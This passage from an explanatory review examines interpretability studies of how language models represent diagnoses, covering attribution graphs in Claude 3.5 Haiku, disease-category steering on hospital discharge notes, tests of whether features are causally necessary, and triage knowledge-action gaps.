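3. Choose an intervention layer, calculate how the new values change the MLP outputs up to that layer, and hold those outputs at the changed values.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the later features and the answer with those of the unaltered run.

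The attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

Ameisen and colleagues suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation, because setting them to zero often has too little effect to change the answer. They suspect that this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. If a feature has an activation of 4, setting it to 0 removes four units of its direction, while setting it to −4 shifts the activations by eight. JumpReLU never produces a negative value, so the feature could not have put the model in this state by itself. Suppressing preeclampsia in this way both removes the diagnosis and pushes the model in the opposite direction.

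An intervention's effect can depend on its strength. In the acronym experiment, the researchers suppressed a group that promotes the letter A. Multiplying the group's activation by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a noticeable one. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. They also typically tried several layers and used the one where the intervention had the largest effect, so their reported effects are likely larger than those at an average layer.

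When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the group of preeclampsia features, the features for associated symptoms became less active. The model's most likely answer changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. The researchers point out that gallbladder disease was the other diagnosis the model had represented, although the new answer can be explained in other ways.

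The drop in the symptom features is weaker evidence than it may seem. Because the procedure holds the MLP outputs in place, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, and any effect before the intervention layer is guaranteed to match it. Ameisen and colleagues say researchers get such effects "for free". The suppressed group also included features that respond to discussions of preeclampsia's symptoms, so some loss of symptom-related activity was to be expected.

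The change in the answer is better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the output the most important test of a graph because the procedure does not guarantee them. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of suppression, so they could not have adjusted the groups to get a neater result.

In other tests, graphs predicted the effects of interventions fairly well over short distances. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off the features in the graphs one at a time and compared the predicted influence on later features with the actual change. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predictions ranked the effects perfectly. They also compared how the replacement and original models responded to the same disturbance. The changes were similar in direction one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. A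 path from findings to a diagnosis, then to a symptom and an answer, may run through many layers, so the graph alone does not reliably show that the original model follows it.

Lindsey and colleagues generally set features to a negative multiple of their original values, but their written description of the preeclampsia experiment does not state how strong the suppression was or how strong it had to be to change the answer. It also mentions no control, such as suppressing the biliary features or some unrelated group equally strongly.

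The researchers tested the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin more thoroughly than the preeclampsia case. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that prompt the model to name a capital. When the researchers suppressed the features for "capital" instead, the capital-naming features weakened and the Texas features barely changed. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. For the pregnant woman, comparable experiments would suppress the biliary features and check whether the model still asked about vision. They would also replace the preeclampsia features with those for a third diagnosis and check whether the model asked about a symptom of that disease.

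The experiment is good evidence that the preeclampsia features affected the answer on this prompt. The evidence that they did so because they represent preeclampsia is weaker, and rests largely on the fact that "decreased appetite" makes medical sense as a replacement. An addition experiment shows why one sensible replacement is weak evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives 95 for 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from adding 6 to itself, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn readers to be cautious about the neat interpretation of the first result.

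### The other three patients

Lindsey and colleagues describe three similar prompts more briefly. Each asks for the single most useful question or symptom to ask about, and each graph explains the first word of the answer.

| Patient | Answer | Features that raised the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 35, with a sudden, severe headache at the back of her head that began at the gym, plus nausea and dizziness | Neck stiffness | Sudden "thunderclap" headache; subarachnoid haemorrhage (a type of stroke caused by bleeding around the brain); neurological symptoms in general |
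| Woman, 24, with a severe headache, confusion, fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, recently back from a college dormitory | Rash | Meningitis |
| Man, 45, with a month of worsening fatigue and breathlessness, and ankles that swell by evening | Chest pain | Acute coronary syndrome and angina; heart failure; cardiovascular symptoms in general |

They do not describe suppressing anything in these three cases, so the graphs remain untested hypotheses about how Claude arrived at its answers.

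In all three graphs, features for an unstated condition contribute to a reasonable question. This makes it less likely that the preeclampsia case was a fluke, although four prompts in much the same form are a very small sample. The graphs provide less support for the claim that the model weighed one diagnosis against another.

For the woman with the sudden headache, features for the symptoms of meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not a particularly likely diagnosis. In the graph, they received input from the headache features and from the features for subarachnoid haemorrhage, and the haemorrhage features made them more active. Evidence for a haemorrhage should have made meningitis less likely if the two conditions were competing to explain the headache. This looks more like an association between related conditions than a comparison of them. It may have done no harm here,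 because both can cause a stiff neck, but a similar association could mislead the model about a patient for whom the two diagnoses call for different questions.

The meningitis case is the simplest. Features for a stiff or painful neck activated features for meningitis, which made "rash" more likely. The model's written explanation was that asking about a rash would help distinguish meningitis from other causes. But the path that Lindsey and colleagues describe contains only meningitis and a sign associated with it, with no competing diagnosis. Asking about a rash may well be right, but this path would produce the same question whether or not any other disease was plausible.

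The man with swollen ankles is the most interesting case because two diagnoses contributed to the answer. Features for swollen ankles and breathlessness activated the heart failure features, which in turn activated features for coughing and other respiratory symptoms. There was no comparably clear path from his symptoms to acute coronary syndrome.

Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions, partly because features for both pushed the answer in the same direction. A model that added up everything it associated with heart trouble could produce the same pattern without taking into account that chest pain is more typical of one condition than the other.

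Lindsey and colleagues also could not tell whether the model favoured asking about chest pain because acute coronary syndrome can kill quickly. That would be a sound clinical reason to ask even if the condition were unlikely, and the model gave a similar reason in its written explanation. A researcher could test this by changing the case. A model responding mainly to danger should keep asking about chest pain even when other findings make acute coronary syndrome very unlikely and the answer would tell a doctor little. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether a graph can show a model choosing a question to separate two almost equally likely diagnoses.

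### What the graphs can miss

Lindsey and colleagues call the preeclampsia case a proof of concept. The patient had textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis, while real cases are often much more ambiguous. They warn that one brief case study does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. They also report that the model seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. Part of its processing followed logical steps like those in the preeclampsia graph, but the graphs for other cases were messier.

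The published cases are also a selection of successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all subjects, including poetry and arithmetic. They give no separate figure for medicine, where the rate could be higher or lower. When a graph fails, the model may still have used a diagnosis that the method could not find.

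#### Attention

Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved from one part of the prompt to another, but not why the model moved it. This is a serious limitation for multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" mostly to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", and left out how the model had identified 1945 as correct. They later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

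Many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. An attribution graph for an exam question about a pregnant woman could explain why the model wrote "B" without including the diagnosis as a step. The preeclampsia prompt avoids this problem because the model had to name a symptom rather than an answer letter.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs. The medical cases, published four months earlier, still lack these explanations.

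#### Diagnoses that the model has ruled out

By default, a graph includes only active features. This is a serious gap because much of differential diagnosis consists of ruling conditions out. If a patient's lack of fever reduces a model's features for an infection to zero, the graph omits both those features and any sign that the missing fever was the reason. A researcher who saw only the remaining diagnosis might conclude that the model had never represented the infection.

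Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts to find such features. In one study, the researchers asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then repeated the question with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Features for being unable to answer were active for Batkin, but Jordan's name suppressed them. The medical equivalent would be to describe the same patient with and without a fever and look for features active in only one version. The published descriptions of the four medical cases do not include such a pair.

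#### Missing and misnamed features

Error nodes can also hide the crucial step. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. Claude refused the request, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. They suspect that the transcoder was trained on too little text of that kind. Hospital notes full of abbreviations and typos might cause a milder version of this problem. The four medical prompts do not test for it because they are all written in clean prose.

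Features are often narrower than their names suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. A "preeclampsia" group of features taken from one patient may therefore leave out features that represent the disease in another, so researchers can't assume that one group will cover many patients.

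Feature names can also be wrong. After reading example texts, the researchers thought one addition feature was for sums that end in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They found the mistake by checking how the feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can check a preeclampsia feature against every possible patient, so such errors are harder to catch in medicine.

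#### Steps that the transcoder merges

A cross-layer transcoder can also merge several steps of a path into one. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. The graph from ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, contained a chain in which features for the city and the country repeatedly strengthened each other. The cross-layer graph did not contain this chain. If a model's representations of a disease and its symptoms reinforced each other in the same way, a cross-layer graph might show a single step from the symptoms to the diagnosis.

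### Newer models and attempts at replication

The preeclampsia result describes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024 and now two years old. Lindsey and colleagues list as open questions whether the same mechanisms occur in other models and how they change as models grow. The model they studied gave its answer before its explanation, whereas many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. Each attribution graph explains one token, so a researcher tracing a diagnosis through several pages of reasoning would have to choose which of thousands of tokens to examine.

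In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let other researchers build attribution graphs for models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The software library, *circuit-tracer*, calculates the direct effects between features, displays the graph, and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website that also hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs.

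The computing and reading time required is one obstacle to repeating the medical work in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text, they estimate about 3,844 hours. Someone then has to read the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and form an overall picture in one or two hours, with interventions taking more time. At that rate, reading the graphs for a hundred patients would take 100 to 200 hours.

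Later studies have extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process images as well as text, and still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *ADAG* (2026) reduces the manual work by using a language model to summarise what each group of features does. *ADAG* comes closest to the medical cases, because one of its two main sets of prompts concerns harmful medical advice, which it studies in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. However, that part of the study is about the model's sensitivity to harmful advice, not how it gets from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis.

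Replications of the preeclampsia experiment in newer or open models are hard to find. The most useful replication would add the missing controls, report how strong each suppression was, and use many patients whose leading diagnosis is less obvious than preeclampsia was in a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 162/98.

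## Strengthening disease concepts across thousands of hospital notes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled experiment than the one in the preeclampsia case. They used 8,617 hospital notes and eleven open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, rather than one short prompt and one closed model. They chose the layer and strength of each intervention on half of the notes, measured its effect on the other half, and compared it with controls. But they studied broad categories of disease, such as all circulatory disorders, whereas Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features for a single diagnosis. They also mostly strengthened these concepts, which tests something different from suppressing them.

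### From billing codes to directions

The notes are discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, and they come from a research database called MIMIC-IV. Trained coders read each summary and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases, chiefly for billing. Individual codes are very specific, and hospitals sometimes carry them over from earlier visits. The researchers therefore used only the main code for each note and sorted the notes into 17 chapters, most of which correspond to an organ system. They kept at most 1,000 notes per chapter, and used a subset of 4,334 notes for the largest models. (The counts they list for the 17 chapters add up to 9,217, so either the total or some of the counts must be wrong.)

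For each note, they averaged the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens and passed the result through a sparse autoencoder to get a list of feature strengths, f. The direction for chapter C is

v_C = W_dec × [(mean of f over notes in C) − (mean of f over all other notes)]

This is the difference between averages described earlier, taken over features instead of raw activations and then decoded back into the residual stream.

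The chapters were easy to read from the activations. At its best layer, the best single feature for a chapter had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models, on notes held out from its selection. A probe on the whole activation vector reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. With each patient's notes kept in the same half of the data, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B-Base was still 0.877.

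They also applied the Qwen directions, without refitting them, to questions written in patients' own style. The AUROC fell only from 0.868 to 0.815 in Qwen3.5-27B. In Qwen3-8B-Base it fell from 0.792 to 0.630, leaving less than half of the original advantage over guessing.

However, the notes usually state the diagnosis. In the classification task described below, the researchers kept every section of the summary, including the one headed "Discharge Diagnosis". A model could represent the circulatory chapter because it had read "acute myocardial infarction", without inferring anything from the patient's symptoms. The preeclampsia prompt was a harder test in this respect because it never named the disease.

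### What the features respond to

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked whether the features respond to more than disease names. They took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on different kinds of text. These are the averages for the Qwen models:

| Text | Active features, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10 |
| A diagnosis on its own, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 |
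| The title of the chapter | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full notes from the neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport and food | 0–0.016 |

The 10 in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the features. They conclude from the other rows that the features respond to the clinical story as a whole. But the comparison with a bare diagnosis is uneven because a discharge summary has far more tokens than a two- or three-word label, and therefore far more chances to activate a feature.

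The notes from the neighbouring chapter are a fairer comparison, since they are the same kind of document. So few features were active on them that note length and general medical vocabulary cannot explain the result. But a heart patient's note also contains the names of heart drugs, tests and operations, and a feature that responded only to those would pass this test too. A stricter test would delete the discharge diagnosis and every disease name from the notes and check whether the features stayed active.

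### Steering towards the correct chapter

To find out whether the directions affect a model's answers, the researchers showed each model a discharge summary and asked which of 17 lettered chapters the main diagnosis belonged to. They then repeated the task while adding a multiple of the correct chapter's direction to the residual stream at the last token before the answer:

h′ = h + α v̂_C

Here v̂_C is v_C scaled to a length of 1, and α is the strength. They tried strengths from −100 to +100 at every layer.

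The researchers knew the correct chapter and chose the direction to match it, so this kind of steering gives the model the answer in another form. The experiment tests whether the model can use that answer.

From letter G onwards, the list of options paired chapter names with the wrong ranges of codes. For example, "Diseases of the Circulatory System" appeared beside 460–519, the codes for respiratory diseases, and the name of the injuries chapter was missing. A model that went by the codes would therefore choose a different letter from one that went by the names. The steered and unsteered runs used the same list, so the comparison between them is still informative, but some of the improvement may have come from resolving this conflict between names and codes.

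A higher probability for the correct letter could have several explanations that have nothing to do with the disease category. The researchers designed four controls to test them:

| Control | What they changed | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | They assigned notes to chapters at random and built the directions again | The procedure produces a helpful direction from any grouping of notes |
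| Wrong chapter | They added the direction for a different chapter | Any push towards medical content helps |
| Random direction | They added a random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of this size helps |
| Answer letter | They added the direction that most directly raises the probability of the correct letter | The chapter direction is a disguised push towards "H" or "B" |

Random directions are a useful control because they contain almost none of the concept. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which uses the same control to study how models choose a language, notes that a random vector in 2,048 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

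On this task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues give effect sizes only for the random directions. For the answer letters, they report that the chapter directions were almost perpendicular to the letter directions in Qwen3-8B-Base (a cosine of 0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction) and that adding the letter direction did not reproduce the effect. They describe the shuffled-label and wrong-chapter controls but give no figures for them here, so readers cannot judge how firmly these controls rule out those two explanations.

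### How much the answers changed

Without steering, Qwen3-8B-Base assigned the correct letter an average probability of 0.376, compared with 0.059 for random guessing among the 17 options. Adding the chapter direction, multiplied by 30, at layer 23 raised the correct letter's average probability by 0.0685, to about 0.445.

The researchers then subtracted the effect of random directions and called the remainder chapter-specific. For this model it was 0.044, about two-thirds of the total. The split is approximate because the researchers had measured the chapter-specific effect at an earlier setting, at most a few layers away from the one used for the total.

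The results for other models varied widely:

| Model | Baseline | Change | 95% interval | Chapter-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.0685 | 0.0652 to 0.0719 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.0692 | 0.0645 to 0.0739 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.0406 | 0.0364 to 0.0447 | +0.057 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.496 | +0.0193 | 0.0154 to 0.0231 | +0.025 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.483 | +0.0057 | 0.0030 to 0.0084 | −0.003 |
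| Gemma-3-27B (pretrained) | 0.321 | +0.0015 | −0.0005 to 0.0036 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 0.553 | +0.0014 | −0.0005 to 0.0036 | 0.000 |

For both versions of Gemma-3-27B, the interval includes zero, so steering may have had no effect. For MedGemma-4B, random directions raised the correct answer slightly more than the chapter directions did. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder, which they borrowed from the model MedGemma-4B was built on. This is possible, but MedGemma-27B also had a borrowed autoencoder and improved the most of any Gemma model.

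The chapter-specific figure subtracts the effect of random pushes of the same size, so it can be misleading on its own. For the pretrained Gemma-3-27B it is 0.033, even though steering barely changed the answers, because random pushes lowered the probability of the correct letter by 0.032. This suggests that pushes along the chapter direction disrupt the model less than pushes along most others, which is a weaker finding than an improvement in its answers. The subtraction also explains why the chapter-specific effect for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base is larger than the total effect.

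Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that all eleven models causally use the chapter directions. The evidence for this is good in the Qwen models and fair in MedGemma-27B. In the other Gemma models, the effects are too small, or too close to those of random directions, to support the claim with much confidence.

II-Medical-8B, a medical version of Qwen3-8B, gave the same letter for about 98% of notes. It scored 6.2%, barely better than guessing, although its activations separated the chapters well. Steering raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135. The chapter-specific part of this increase was 0.057 and the random part was 0.016, a ratio of about 3.5. The published ratio, "roughly thirty-five times", apparently has a misplaced decimal point. The model would still have been wrong most of the time, but steering did move its answers toward the correct letter, whereas attempts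 to correct triage errors, described in the next section, failed.

#### Which direction does the model use?

For three models, the researchers compared their directions with simpler ones, made by subtracting average activations without an autoencoder. Both kinds came from the same notes, and the researchers used them at the same layers and strengths. At layer 25 of Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the correct letter changed as follows:

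| Strength | Simple difference | Autoencoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| +10 | +0.003 | +0.017 |
| +30 | −0.005 | +0.038 |
| +100 | −0.159 | +0.003 |

Even the better direction stopped helping when the push was too strong. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the simple difference includes things that accompany a chapter without contributing to the answer, much like the abbreviations in the earlier preeclampsia example. If so, part of each push adds activity that later layers ignore or that disrupts them.

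The better direction isn't necessarily the one the model relies on, either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the later layers of a large model are insensitive to many changes in its activations. Researchers can add any of these changes to a steering direction without altering the output, so many directions work equally well. Successful steering therefore cannot establish that a particular direction is the model's own representation of a disease.

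### Why the best layer for reading is not the best for steering

The chapters were almost equally easy to read at every depth, but steering worked much better at some layers than at others. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the correct letter varied by 0.283 between the weakest and strongest interventions at one group of layers, but by only 0.022 at the layers where the chapter was marginally easiest to read. In all five Qwen models, the best layer for steering differed from the best layer for reading and lay roughly 60% to 85% of the way through the network.

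A probe only requires information to be present at a layer, while steering also requires later layers to respond to it. Strengthening the chapter will have little effect if the model has already selected a letter, and later layers may overwrite the change if it is made too early. Probing and steering also used different positions, since the researchers read the chapter from an average over the whole note but steered only at the last token, where the information may matter at only some layers.

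Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a similar gap with simple factual prompts, such as capitals and arithmetic. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small neural network recovered the answers from the activations more than 70% of the time, while the logit lens recovered none. Steering at the middle layer had little or no effect but worked in the late layers, where the logit lens could recover the answer. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the best logit-lens accuracy predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

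Billa attributes this to the model's output step being approximately linear. Adding a direction to the activations changes each word's score by roughly the amount that the output step assigns to that direction. A direction that points towards the right word therefore raises that word's score, but one that represents the same fact in another form may not.

This cannot fully explain the hospital notes results, because the chapter directions were nearly perpendicular to those for the answer letters. Later layers must have converted "circulatory" into "H". The best layer would then need to be early enough for later layers to make that conversion, and late enough for the push to still affect the answer.

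Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering is most effective in the later layers because these govern how a model turns its internal computation into an answer. The Gemma results don't fit this account, since steering worked best at layers ranging from 2 to 11 in networks with at least 34 layers. Most of the Gemma effects were tiny, so the best layer may mean little in those cases, but MedGemma-27B showed a clear effect and its best layer was 11.

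### Steering a model while it writes

Choosing a letter is far from what a doctor would ask of a model, so the researchers also had three models each write free-text diagnoses for 1,624 notes. They added the correct chapter's direction at every generated token, then checked whether the diagnosis fell in that chapter.

| Model | Additional correct diagnoses per 100 | Answers that changed | p-value |
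|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.1 | 74 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2.3 | 136 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 1.2 | 118 | 0.080 |

For Qwen3-8B-Base, the gain is 18 more correct diagnoses out of 1,624. If each of the 74 changed answers switched between right and wrong, steering corrected about 46 and made about 28 wrong. In all three models, steering with the true chapter worked better than steering with a random direction, and steering with the wrong chapter worked worst. This comparison is the study's clearest evidence that the content of the direction matters, although one of the three results is not significant at the 5% level.

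The right strength differed between models. On Gemma-3-4B, the strength that had worked for Qwen3-8B-Base changed only 13 of the 1,624 answers, and a random direction changed 12. If the researchers had not counted the changed answers, they might have concluded that Gemma did not use the direction, when they had hardly altered its activations. They then scaled the strength to the typical distance between chapters in each model's activations.

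The researchers present the experiment as a realistic use of steering because a hospital often knows a patient's department before the model reads the notes. This is reasonable for a tool that serves one department, but they used the correct chapter every time, and a patient in a cardiology ward can turn out to have a lung disease. Since the wrong chapter made the answers worse, the benefit would depend on how often the department matched the diagnosis.

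A hospital could also give the model this information in words. Telling each of the ten models tested that it was a specialist in the relevant field raised its accuracy on the lettered task by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. Naming an irrelevant specialty made almost no difference to the Qwen models. Naming the relevant specialty also increased activity along the correct chapter's direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a sign that the role works through the model's clinical concepts, but they did not test whether blocking the increase would remove the gain in accuracy.

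### What two clinicians preferred

The researchers next asked whether clinicians prefer answers that the model wrote while the relevant chapter was more active. They took bone, joint and muscle cases from HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations, and had Qwen3.5-27B answer each one three times, once with no assigned role, once as a specialist in the relevant field and once as a specialist in another field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing which was which.

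For each answer, the researchers measured activity along the musculoskeletal direction, subtracted the average for all 17 chapters, and averaged the result over the tokens to get a score. Before seeing any ratings, they predicted that the clinicians would prefer the answer with the higher score.

After the researchers excluded three cases and set aside ties, 194 judgments remained. The prediction was right in 55.7% of them, not significantly better than chance (p = 0.13). Accuracy was 66% for the half of the pairs with the largest differences in activity, and 76% (38 of 50 judgments) for the top quarter. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

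The 76% figure is less reliable than it looks. The analysis plan the researchers describe includes the overall test and a breakdown by type of comparison, but not by size of difference. Two people rated each pair, so the 50 judgments come from fewer than 50 pairs, and the reported significance overstates the amount of independent evidence.

The score may also have measured whether an answer stayed on topic. The largest differences tended to be between answers with no assigned role and answers in the role of the wrong specialist. In one case, a model playing a specialist in another field answered a question about back pain by overemphasising cancer and blood disorders, and a rater objected. Such an answer would contain less about bones and joints, which would both lower its musculoskeletal score and make a clinician dislike it. For pairs comparing no role with the relevant specialist, the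 prediction was right only 48.4% of the time.

The raters preferred the model's answers with no role to its answers as the relevant specialist by 41 to 23. Their comments show that this was partly because the specialist role led the model to invent details. In one progress note, it made up a full set of vital signs, including a blood pressure of 128/78. The activations did not show this problem, so an answer can be about the right part of the body, with the right chapter active throughout, and still be clinically unsafe.

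### Whether the models depend on these directions

Even where steering worked well, the chapters are too broad for a differential diagnosis. They would separate preeclampsia, in the pregnancy chapter, from an inflamed gallbladder, in the digestive chapter. But heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, which Lindsey and colleagues could not show Claude comparing, are both in the circulatory chapter, so a model could represent that chapter perfectly and still be unable to tell them apart.

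Showing that a direction can change an answer does not show that the answer normally depends on it. An injection of adrenaline speeds up the heart, but a patient's heart may be racing because of an overactive thyroid. Similarly, adding the circulatory direction may raise the probability of "H" even if the model usually reaches "H" by matching words in the discharge diagnosis to words in the option.

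To test for dependence, researchers have to remove the direction and see whether the model can still answer. *Steering the Language Axis* gives the usual formula:

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average activation. Suppose a note's activations extend 8 units along the circulatory direction and the average is 5. Removal sets the value to 5, so this direction no longer distinguishes the note from any other. Steering with a strength of −30 would set it to −22, which may be far outside the range the model produces by itself.

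Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used negative strengths, which lowered the probability of the correct letter. This is further evidence that the direction affects the answer, but a negative strength, like the suppression of preeclampsia features, does more than remove the concept. They cite methods for erasing concepts as related work, but they report no experiment, in the main text or the appendices, that removes a chapter direction.

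#### Removing one direction may not be enough

A removal experiment would need some care, because deleting one direction may not remove all the information about a concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small models that tracked simple properties of sequences, such as how deeply brackets were nested. After deleting the direction that a probe had found, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. It was as accurate as the first, because the information was also present in other directions.

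Jiang illustrates this with a model that stores the same value twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the value from the second. If the rest of the model uses the first copy, its answers get much worse even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its answers stay the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model never needed the information.

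Jiang's solution is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe can do better than chance, then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, deleting the probed directions removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy, while deleting random directions removed less than 3%. Some of these representations had seemed unimportant when Jiang deleted only one direction.

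The hospital notes would probably call for the same approach. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found ten features per chapter that distinguished its notes, and they could identify a note's chapter from nearly every layer, so deleting one direction at one layer would almost certainly leave other copies. Starting at the layer where a chapter is easiest to read would also be risky, because in every pretrained model that Jiang examined, the best layer for reading came several layers after the one where deletion did the most damage.

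#### Deleting single features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, published in July, tested removal on a large scale, with words instead of diseases. They looked for features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". This gave them a clear prediction: deleting the feature should make the model less likely to produce that word. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream:

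h′ = h − f_i w_i

where f_i is the feature's strength and w_i its direction in the decoder. They then compared the effect with that of deleting other features of similar strength.

In 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer, deleting the single-word features lowered the word's score significantly more than the controls did. The effect was often small. In Gemma-2-2B with the GemmaScope autoencoders, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter, which reduces the odds of the word by about 23%. Deletions in early layers affected the output less but disrupted more of the processing in later layers.

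Other features often made up for the deleted one. After deleting a feature, Cho and colleagues used the logit lens at the same layer to check whether the word stayed within twice its original rank. With LlamaScope, a set of autoencoders for Llama models, it did for 96% to 98% of features. With GemmaScope, it did for 62% to 71% of features in the two Gemma 2 models and 91% in Gemma-3-1B.

That comparison mixes differences between the autoencoders with differences between the models. Gemma-3-1B allows a cleaner comparison because Cho and colleagues had two sets of autoencoders for it. Deleting single-word features had a significant effect at 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope, but at 18 of 25 layers with the other set. Whether a feature appears necessary therefore depends partly on the autoencoder used to find it.

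In the hospital study, the Qwen and Gemma families each had their own set of autoencoders, so the weak Gemma results may reflect how those models process diseases, or only how well the autoencoders captured that processing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for II-Medical-8B, and its chapter directions closely resembled those from the borrowed one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.835. Removing the chapters with each set of directions in turn would test whether both sets also give similar estimates of how much the model depends on those chapters.

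## Triage tests: danger represented inside but missing from the answer

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A model might represent a case as dangerous and still advise the patient to wait. If so, strengthening that representation might correct the advice. Researchers use the term "knowledge-action gap" for the difference between what they can decode from a model and what appears in its answers. In 2026, two groups looked for this gap inside models, and neither found a reliable way to change the answers by altering activations.

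*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which concerns decisions about cancer treatment, uses a similar name, "knowledge-to-action gap", for something measured from a model's text alone. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. These figures cannot be compared with the ones below, which measure the gap between a model's activations and its answers.

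### A gap of 53 points

*Interpretability Without Actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the rest were anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard. The hazards included severe allergic reactions and obstetric emergencies, but also drug interactions, missed prescriptions and breaches of privacy.

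The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether each message contained a hazard and what to do about it, and searched its replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "seen today". By this count, its replies flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A linear probe on layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers subtracted the sensitivity from the AUROC and described the 53-point difference as the gap between what the model knows and what it does.

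Sensitivity depends on the cut-off for raising an alarm and AUROC does not, so a system could rank cases almost perfectly and still catch only 45% of hazards if its cut-off were very high. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe was right on 96% of the cases, and Qwen's answers were right on 70%. An overly strict cut-off does not explain this gap, because Qwen missed more than half of the hazards while also raising false alarms on 16% of the harmless cases.

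Some of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers counted Qwen's answers. They told the model that a care coordinator had shared the message, so it often replied to the coordinator with advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". They then searched the answers for phrases like "call your doctor", which missed this advice. When they refined the search, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 72.9%, or 105 of 144 hazards. If the refined search only added phrases to the original one, Qwen had recommended action in about 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed, and the gap in accuracy could be as small as 16 points.

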